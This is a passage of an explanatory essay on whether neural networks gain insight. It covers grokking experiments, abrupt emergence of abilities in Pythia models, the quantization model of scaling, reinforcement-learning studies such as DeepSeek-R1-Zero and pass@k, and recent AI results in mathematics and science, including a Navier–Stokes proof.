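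The network answered nearly all the training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the unseen equations until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. Its loss on the unseen equations rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, which developers normally take as a reason to stop training. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking.

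The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. One table listed the results of combining pairs of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of it, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, a network with 25 per cent of the table needs five to eight times as long as one with 30 per cent. With much more of the table, accuracy on unseen equations follows training accuracy more closely and the long delay disappears. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even networks trained on 95 per cent of the table only memorised their training data within the allowed number of steps.

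These tables list results without the reasons for them, but most of the networks still learned the underlying rule. This is evidence against premise 4, at least when the records are enough to determine the rule. It does not apply to the two drug systems described earlier, because they produce identical records.

### How one network learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs had a single layer and added numbers modulo 113, after training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It used the following method:

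1. It turns each number into an angle, so that a becomes a point on a circle at angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency.
2. It combines the points for a and b, using standard trigonometric identities, into a point at the sum of their angles. A sum that goes past 113 simply continues round the circle.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.
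4. It repeats this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

The extra frequencies matter because, on any one circle, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. For 50 + 80, the right answer is 17. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 18 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies significantly worsened its performance, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70 per cent.

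They then used the method to analyse the training run with two measures. Restricted loss measures the network's error when it uses only the five frequencies, so it falls as the network learns the method. Excluded loss measures its error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. An epoch is one pass through all the training pairs.

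| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Answers are memorised, and the five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The network had therefore built its method before its test scores improved. The scores jumped when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the results on new pairs. The network changed how it represented the problem, as the definition of insight requires, but gradually, over about 8,000 epochs.

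So far, this method can reveal a developing ability mainly in hindsight, because both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen, and they needed a great deal of manual work to understand a network that only does addition.

### Why the amount of data matters

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network. One memorises answers and the other applies the rule. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so it minimises

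total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Both circuits can get every training example right, so the penalty favours whichever does so with smaller parameters. Grokking occurs when the circuit that applies the rule needs smaller parameters but takes longer to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts to the rule.

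The amount of data matters because a memorising circuit has to store each new example, whereas a rule covers new examples without storing them. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. These networks needed larger parameters for the same confidence as the number of examples grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the rule starts to need smaller parameters than memorising does.

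The theory predicted that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorising if it continued training on too few examples. Nobody had reported this effect before. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks got every one right, then continued training them on only some of the sums. With 800 to 1,000 examples, some networks fell to about 70 per cent accuracy on the full test. With even fewer examples, accuracy dropped to nearly zero, although the networks still got all their remaining training examples right. The researchers had added no misleading examples and had only made memorising easier again by shrinking the training set.

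They also trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, close to the estimated critical size. In at least six, the two circuits ended in balance and the network had partial accuracy on unseen sums. One network with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55 per cent accuracy for ten million epochs before it reached 100.

This is the clearest case in which more data brings a sudden gain in generalisation. Below the critical size, a network only memorises, however long it trains, while above it the same design learns the rule. The exact threshold is less clear, since networks starting from scratch needed about twice as many examples as networks that had already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues call the idea of a single critical size oversimplified. Their theory depends on weight decay, but the division example from Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary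 training also tends to keep parameters small, though less strongly than weight decay does.

Other experiments show that the delay is not a sign of deep understanding. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it on arithmetic. They attribute the delay to how the training and test losses depend on the size of the parameters. More training does not always lead a model to generalize. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a model with 10.6 million parameters that trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. The model scored about 98 per cent on familiar kinds of sum but stayed at zero on the combinations of 5 and 7 held out of training.

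### Abilities that arrive at random times

Language models learn many things at once, and Varma and colleagues expect the mechanisms to vary widely in speed and efficiency, without the clean split between two circuits. But a single ability can still appear abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size and 154 saved copies of each model.

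They tested four simple abilities:

- **Copying:** finishing a string of numbers that the prompt has already shown once.
- **Repetition:** completing a word from its earlier appearance, such as "atten-" with "tion".
- **Pattern completion:** giving the next entry in a numbered list.
- **Indirect objects:** working out which of two people, John or Mary, a sentence must end with.

A model counted as having an ability once it gave the right next token the highest probability. In the copying test, some of the smaller models never passed, depending on the random seed, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models passed earlier on average, but the time varied widely between models of the same size. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Because probability is a smooth measure,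 strict scoring cannot explain the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention. An attention head is a part of the network that sets how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position, and the resulting set of weights is its attention pattern. They tested whether these patterns had been the missing piece:

1. They took the first saved copy with the ability and the copy just before it.
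2. They ran the same prompt through the later copy and recorded every head's attention pattern.
3. They ran the prompt through the earlier copy again and again, each time forcing one head to use its later pattern, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.
4. They forced the 16 heads with the largest effects to use their later patterns all at once.

This recovered most of the ability in the earlier copy, so the rest of the network could already use the right information once attention supplied it. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers had chosen the heads that helped most. The two copies were also at most 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run, so the experiment made the ability appear only slightly earlier.

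The repetition task depends on what Catherine Olsson and colleagues called induction heads in 2022. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier A and predicts B. The important attention patterns for copying included those of one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the text to copy. The procedure works even for a name the model has never seen before, so the model learned something small but general from text that never describes it.

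As in the experiments by Du and colleagues, more text brought new abilities to models of fixed size. But each test used a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task began to work at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, two copying prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most important heads, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance. The models therefore reused some parts across prompts, but they did not learn to copy everything at once. Baherwani and colleagues add that all their models were small and the abilities elementary.

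### Rules that the networks did not find

The same researchers then built two artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In the first, the network receives a row of random zeros and ones and has to produce a second row. Each new digit depends on whether a fixed set of positions in the first row contains an odd or even number of ones. With 16-digit rows and three positions per set, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped. In one drop they examined closely, two heads had jointly learned the positions for one output digit.

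With rows of 8 digits, networks learned the rule for sets of any size. With 16 digits, sets of about half the row became very difficult to learn. With 32, networks failed to learn almost every version within 10,000 steps, except those where each digit depended on one position or on all of them. The number of possible sets may be part of the reason, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

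In the second task, each cell in a row changes colour based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The network has to infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applies. The attention pattern is simple, but longer rows made it harder to find, and with 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps.

Then the researchers increased the networks' attention to the right positions. Before this change, a network had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on a version of the first task with 16 digits and sets of 8. After it, that version took fewer than 1,000 steps to learn. The 512-cell task also became learnable almost at once.

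The examples contained everything needed to work out the rule, but the networks had not learned which parts of the input to use. **Data can fully determine a rule that a particular network still fails to learn in a given amount of training.** This gives some support to premise 4, though not for the argument's stated reason, since nothing was missing from the records. Longer training might also have worked.

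Changing the network's design made a large difference. More attention heads helped on both tasks. A different network, MLP-Mixer, learned the first task about ten times faster than the standard design but did worse on the second. This bears on premise 5, because a research idea achieved what 10,000 steps of training had not.

Changing the training data may also help. In a preliminary experiment with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Repetition then tended to appear earlier, but pattern completion showed no consistent gain.

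### How many jumps make a smooth curve

If models learn abruptly, why does their loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. A piece might be a fact or a skill. Some are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The k-th piece matters for a share of predictions

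p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1. The avoidable part of the loss after n pieces is then roughly proportional to n^−α, a smooth curve of the kind that scaling laws describe.

For example, take α = 1, so p(k) is about 0.61/k². Suppose the loss on a prediction is 3 if the model lacks the required skill and 1 if it has it, and that learning a skill takes 100 examples that use it.

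| Skills learned | Training examples needed | Predictions still lacking a skill | Average loss | Drop in loss from the last skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 | 5.8% | 1.116 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 1.6 million | 0.60% | 1.0121 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 160 million | 0.06% | 1.0012 | 0.0000012 |

The model learns each skill in a single jump, but learning the thousandth skill lowers the average loss by about a millionth. That drop would be too small to notice on a graph of the loss, even if the skill were the one researchers had been waiting for.

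The example also applies to premise 2. If text calls for a skill only once in a billion predictions, the model needs about 100 billion examples to learn it. On this account, a model trained on a record that seldom reveals reasons would take longer to learn to work them out, and would be unable to learn this only if the record never revealed them. Researchers do not know how often ordinary text requires that skill.

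Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real language is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens requires several skills. They may be right, but gradual learning would produce much the same curves, so they cannot confirm the idea.

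According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the benefit of larger models well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. It also underestimates the exponent for data in the corrected Chinchilla formula. From the formula's exponent for model size, 0.348, the theory predicts 0.258 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366.

### Grokking in large-scale pretraining

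Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks and simple patterns. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using ten saved copies from its pretraining. They reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levelled off well before the model improved on related test questions, but they found no single moment at which the whole model began to generalise.

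This finding needs checking because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so each group's score was bound to rise around that time. They also fine-tuned every saved copy of the model before testing it. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the results may therefore not reflect pretraining alone, and that Li and colleagues' study had no separate set of unseen examples to compare with the training data.

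Muckatira and colleagues tried to make that comparison using grammar. They trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens, and tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. They separated test items whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on familiar phrases before they did so on unfamiliar ones.

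The researchers had selected patterns on which they could measure a delay, then dropped a sixth because it showed none. Random regroupings of the items rarely produced such long delays, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could be what makes them easier. The delays were also far shorter than in the arithmetic experiments, since the entire run lasted only 2,000 steps.

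A large model could learn a rule abruptly without a long period of memorising first. Power and colleagues found that the gap between memorising and generalising shrinks as the data grows. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough examples, the gap vanished, and the loss on seen and unseen sums fell sharply at the same time. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text and repeats little of it, so a long delay may be the wrong thing to look for in a large model.

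## Insight while solving a problem

A model can also change its approach partway through an answer, after its training is over. Dwarkesh Patel found this kind of insight missing in the models of early 2025. It is relevant mainly to premise 5 (which rules out other methods) because reinforcement learning rewards any way of working that leads to right answers, even if nobody has written it down.

### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

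The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which started as a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human examples would restrict what the model could discover. The prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but not how to reason. Each training step had four parts:

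1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in subjects such as maths, coding and logic.
2. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format.
3. The procedure compared each attempt's reward r with those of the other attempts at the same question, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It made the text of attempts with a positive A more likely, and the text of attempts with a negative A less likely.

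If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and only correctness counts, each right attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at about $202,000, excluding pretraining. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

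The "aha moment" came in an answer by a half-trained version of the model. The question asked for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice, which gave it an awkward equation containing x⁴. It then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again.

This problem can be solved by seeing it differently. Call the inner root y. Then x² = a − y and y² = a + x, and subtracting the first equation from the second gives y² − x² = x + y. Since x + y is positive, we can divide by it to get y = x + 1. That leaves x² + x + 1 − a = 0, a quadratic that school pupils learn to solve. In the published excerpt, the model announces its aha moment and then squares both sides as it did before, and the excerpt ends before any new method appears. The excerpt shows the model deciding to start again, which is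 useful but is not yet a change in how it represented the problem.

DeepSeek also pointed to a sudden increase in the word "wait". The model hardly used it early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and they say accuracy and length both jumped as a result. A longer limit leaves more room for the model to reconsider, so the timing is poor evidence of a spontaneous leap.

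The general behaviour does seem repeatable. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model in a similar way, without human examples of reasoning. It too began to check its own work and explore several approaches to a problem.

### Do changes of approach help?

Checking and restarting could be signs of insight or just habits of speech. To find out which, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million written attempts at problems. They saved copies of their models throughout training and counted an "aha moment" only if a copy met three conditions on a given problem:

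- **Earlier failure:** all previous copies had usually failed to solve it.
- **Earlier stability:** the previous copies had rarely changed approach while working on it.
- **Better results:** this copy's attempts that included a change of approach succeeded more often than its attempts overall.

The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used. The smallest worked on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way of a trapped car. The other two worked only on maths. GPT-4o read each attempt and judged whether the model had changed its approach, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges.

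| Model | Task | Attempts with a change of approach | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Maths | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Maths | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Maths | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

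Overall, the models changed approach in 6.31 per cent of attempts, and did not do so more often as training went on. Events that met all three conditions occurred in 1.79 per cent of samples.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also report that the smallest model was right in only 2.57 per cent of attempts with a change of approach, compared with 16.44 per cent of the others. That comparison is misleading, because about five sixths of those changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. The maths results are more informative. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, a change of approach went with about 8 percentage points lower accuracy, less than half the difference in the raw figures. Even this does not prove that changing approach does harm. A model may reconsider because its attempt is already going wrong, much as people who call a plumber have more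 leaks than people who don't.

Forcing the model to reconsider, by contrast, improved its accuracy on maths problems. The researchers took each answer from the smallest model, added a sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step, and let it answer again. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, a gain of 8.41 points. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 right answers with wrong ones. A fresh attempt without the prompt would have averaged about 32 per cent again, so luck does not explain the gain. The gain was larger on the fifth of attempts where the model had been least certain, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

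So the models could benefit from a second look but were bad at deciding when to take one. That seems easier to fix than lacking the ability altogether.

The study is limited because its models were tiny by current standards and trained for at most 1,000 steps, a tenth as long as R1-Zero. The method also relied on cues such as "wait" and "actually", so it would have missed a switch to a better framing of a problem that came without such words. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also checked the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and changes of approach did not reliably help those models either. But that check is weak evidence because the paper gives inconsistent rates for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25 per cent in one place and 4.96 per cent in another.

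### More ability, or the same ability more often?

If a model's own changes of approach explain little of the improvement, what does reinforcement learning do? It might teach the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it, or it might only make the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

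pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A model that usually fails on a single attempt can therefore have a high pass@100.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier one 20 per cent of the time and the harder one 2 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it solves the easier one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the harder one.

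| Attempts allowed | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has made the model four times as good on a single attempt, yet fewer problems are now within its reach.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models from several families before and after reinforcement learning, on tests of maths, coding and reasoning about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one closely tracked training run, accuracy on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while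 pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) steadily fell.

With that many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The coding results showed the same pattern, and nobody can pass a coding test by guessing. They also measured the probability that the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was high enough that the original model would readily have produced them itself, but they checked this on only two problems.

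Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the original model. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend those limits. This fits Newman's view that models need many examples of the thinking behind a result. But the worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned much of its reasoning by reinforcement learning rather than from people's records.

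### Why the distinction matters less on long problems

Solving a problem once in a hundred attempts is often of little use. Without a reliable way to recognise the right answer, a user has a hundred answers, most of them wrong. These results therefore support premise 5 less than they may seem to.

The difference also grows with the length of the task. On the ten-step task described earlier, a model that gets each step right 2 per cent of the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would succeed about once in three. If training raises the rate from 2 to 90 per cent, every step was within the original model's ability, but the solution is new for any practical purpose. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly, using theory and experiments, that reinforcement learning improves sub-tasks a model can sometimes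 solve and so lets it build longer solutions that the original model did not produce.

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that much longer reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems that the original model could not solve at all. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) presents their work as the main counterpart to that of Yue and colleagues. However, Liu and colleagues trained on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell where a new strategy came from.

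In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues designed a cleaner test around Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any tape that contained a given sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed every time. Those 12,800 failures mean its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

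Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, for the reason that the formula for A makes clear. Since every attempt failed, the model had no better attempts to learn from. Sun and colleagues got round this in two stages:

1. They gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.
2. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

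The model abruptly learned a procedure that no training text contained, and after training it solved test puzzles it had not practised on. This is the best evidence here against a strict version of premise 5. However, the researchers guided the model towards a solution by giving it partial credit, and for many important problems nobody knows how to score partial progress.

They also tested how far the new skills carried over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained separately on rotating boxes and on rotating objects could often handle both together. They did much worse when a problem needed an unconventional solution, for example when a special starting position makes the ball repeat the same path exactly. Of these tests, this one comes closest to what psychologists call insight, and the models did worst on it.

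### What reinforcement learning needs to start from

Partial credit does not always work. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained models to find routes through networks of points. When the original model never succeeded, neither more detailed rewards nor encouraging more varied attempts helped. Adding easier examples to the training set let the model eventually learn the hard task with the same learning procedure. This is consistent with a theoretical result from Foster and colleagues, who proved, according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability.

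Tang and colleagues' results suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right. In their trillion-parameter model, pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on single attempts kept improving. They interpret this as a period of discovery followed by a longer period in which the model became more reliable. The same model reached 89 per cent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while their 104-billion-parameter model reached 72 per cent after 5,200. Pretraining a bigger model therefore still helped, even though the later improvement came from rewards.

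Tang and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning cannot invent mathematical concepts or proof techniques missing from the pretraining data, but they did not test this. A plateau in pass@1024 shows that one training run stopped reaching new problems on one kind of test. It does not rule out that another run could reach more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found a way past the plateau in several smaller models. The method located problems at the edge of what a model could solve, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved. Because the new ideas came from the teacher, this method alone would not take the most advanced model beyond what anybody already knows.

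So reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it lacked for all practical purposes, if someone can check the results and the model can find a series of achievable steps. Premise 5 is false where both conditions hold, but it remains plausible for work whose quality nobody can quickly judge.

### Solving problems that people have stated

The problems so far all had known answers. Original work is a harder test, and it includes at least three achievements: solving a problem that someone has already stated, choosing a problem worth solving, and inventing a concept that makes many problems easier, as Newton did with gravitation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that language models can invent such concepts and then build on them.

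FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems from Epoch AI, tests only the ability to solve stated problems. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores are not directly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) dealt with errors that had affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale still probably account for less than half of the rise.

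This result challenges any argument made in 2025 that models could not reason their way through research-level maths. But the people who wrote the problems had done part of the research, since they knew that each problem had an answer and that existing methods could reach it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem whose answer nobody had known. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density with no outside forces, they say that

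∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu and ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure (in suitable units) and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion into a smaller and smaller space, while νΔu smooths it out. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether the concentration can win and make the speed grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

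OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the flow can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the solution as a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. It also gives the main stages of the work:

1. Nearly 100 AI agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related problem without viscosity.
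2. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.
3. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that checks each logical step.

Pass@k helps to explain why such an enormous effort can succeed. If 10,000 agents had worked separately, each with a 0.03 per cent chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been about 95 per cent. Lean can identify the one success among thousands of failures. The agents in fact worked together, so this is only a rough picture, but it shows that such a result does not require each agent to be good at having insights. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) used OpenAI's public prices to estimate that the computation cost $6 million to $10 million.

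The proof is probably correct. The Lean code runs as it should, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that "the community seems to have the consensus that it is correct". Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, so people have to check that. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model has produced, if it stands.

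Mathematicians were less impressed with what they could learn from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Gómez-Serrano said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood, though it might help the field after serious rewriting. He complained that it did not explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas connected with other work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem, called it terribly written.

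These complaints matter for more than style. The proof shows that a model can solve a very hard stated problem, but people chose that problem 25 years ago. It is still unclear whether the proof contains a new concept, because experts have not yet worked out which of its ideas are essential. A valuable concept may be hidden in those 166 pages, or the agents may have combined known techniques on a scale that no human team could manage.

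A dispute about where the proof came from makes this harder to judge. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been making progress using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his approach than the company admits. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, Scientific American) also reports rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial. According to International Business Times, the pair's result concerned the Euler equations with an outside force, so it was a different theorem from OpenAI's.

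Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the rumour was valuable because the company learned from it that the problem was probably within reach, which is much of what a researcher needs to know when choosing what to work on. Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. He and Maynard were among 25 Fields Medal winners who signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI later set up an advisory group of mathematicians, including Hairer, to help review and explain new results.

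### Hundreds of new manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) highlights two results. One concerns where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed, cannot equal zero. The other proves the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for a special class of geometric objects.

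OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the collection, and two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement they were still struggling to understand its proof. For now, the theorems in the release that Lean has checked are strong evidence that the Navier–Stokes result was not a single lucky success. The two headline results again answer questions that mathematicians had already asked. Checking the other theorems in Lean doesn't show how many of them anyone will find interesting.

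### Discovery and judgement outside mathematics

In experimental science, it can be hard even to establish what the model contributed. Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, September 2026). But a group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

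If the group is right, people had chosen the problem and made at least some of the key observations before the model was involved. Claude may still have made a useful connection between those observations. To find out, someone would have to compare what the group told the model with what the model later proposed. Until then, the case is weak evidence of independent insight. This problem will become more common as scientists share unpublished work with the systems whose originality they want to judge.

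Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS papers (NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference), so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

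Two projects are a very small sample, and the judges may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. The models are also older than the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The contrast is still informative, because these agents also received a question but no precise statement of what would count as an answer, so they had to decide which experiments were worth doing and what the results meant. This is close to choosing a good problem, and it matters a great deal for whether AI can automate AI research.

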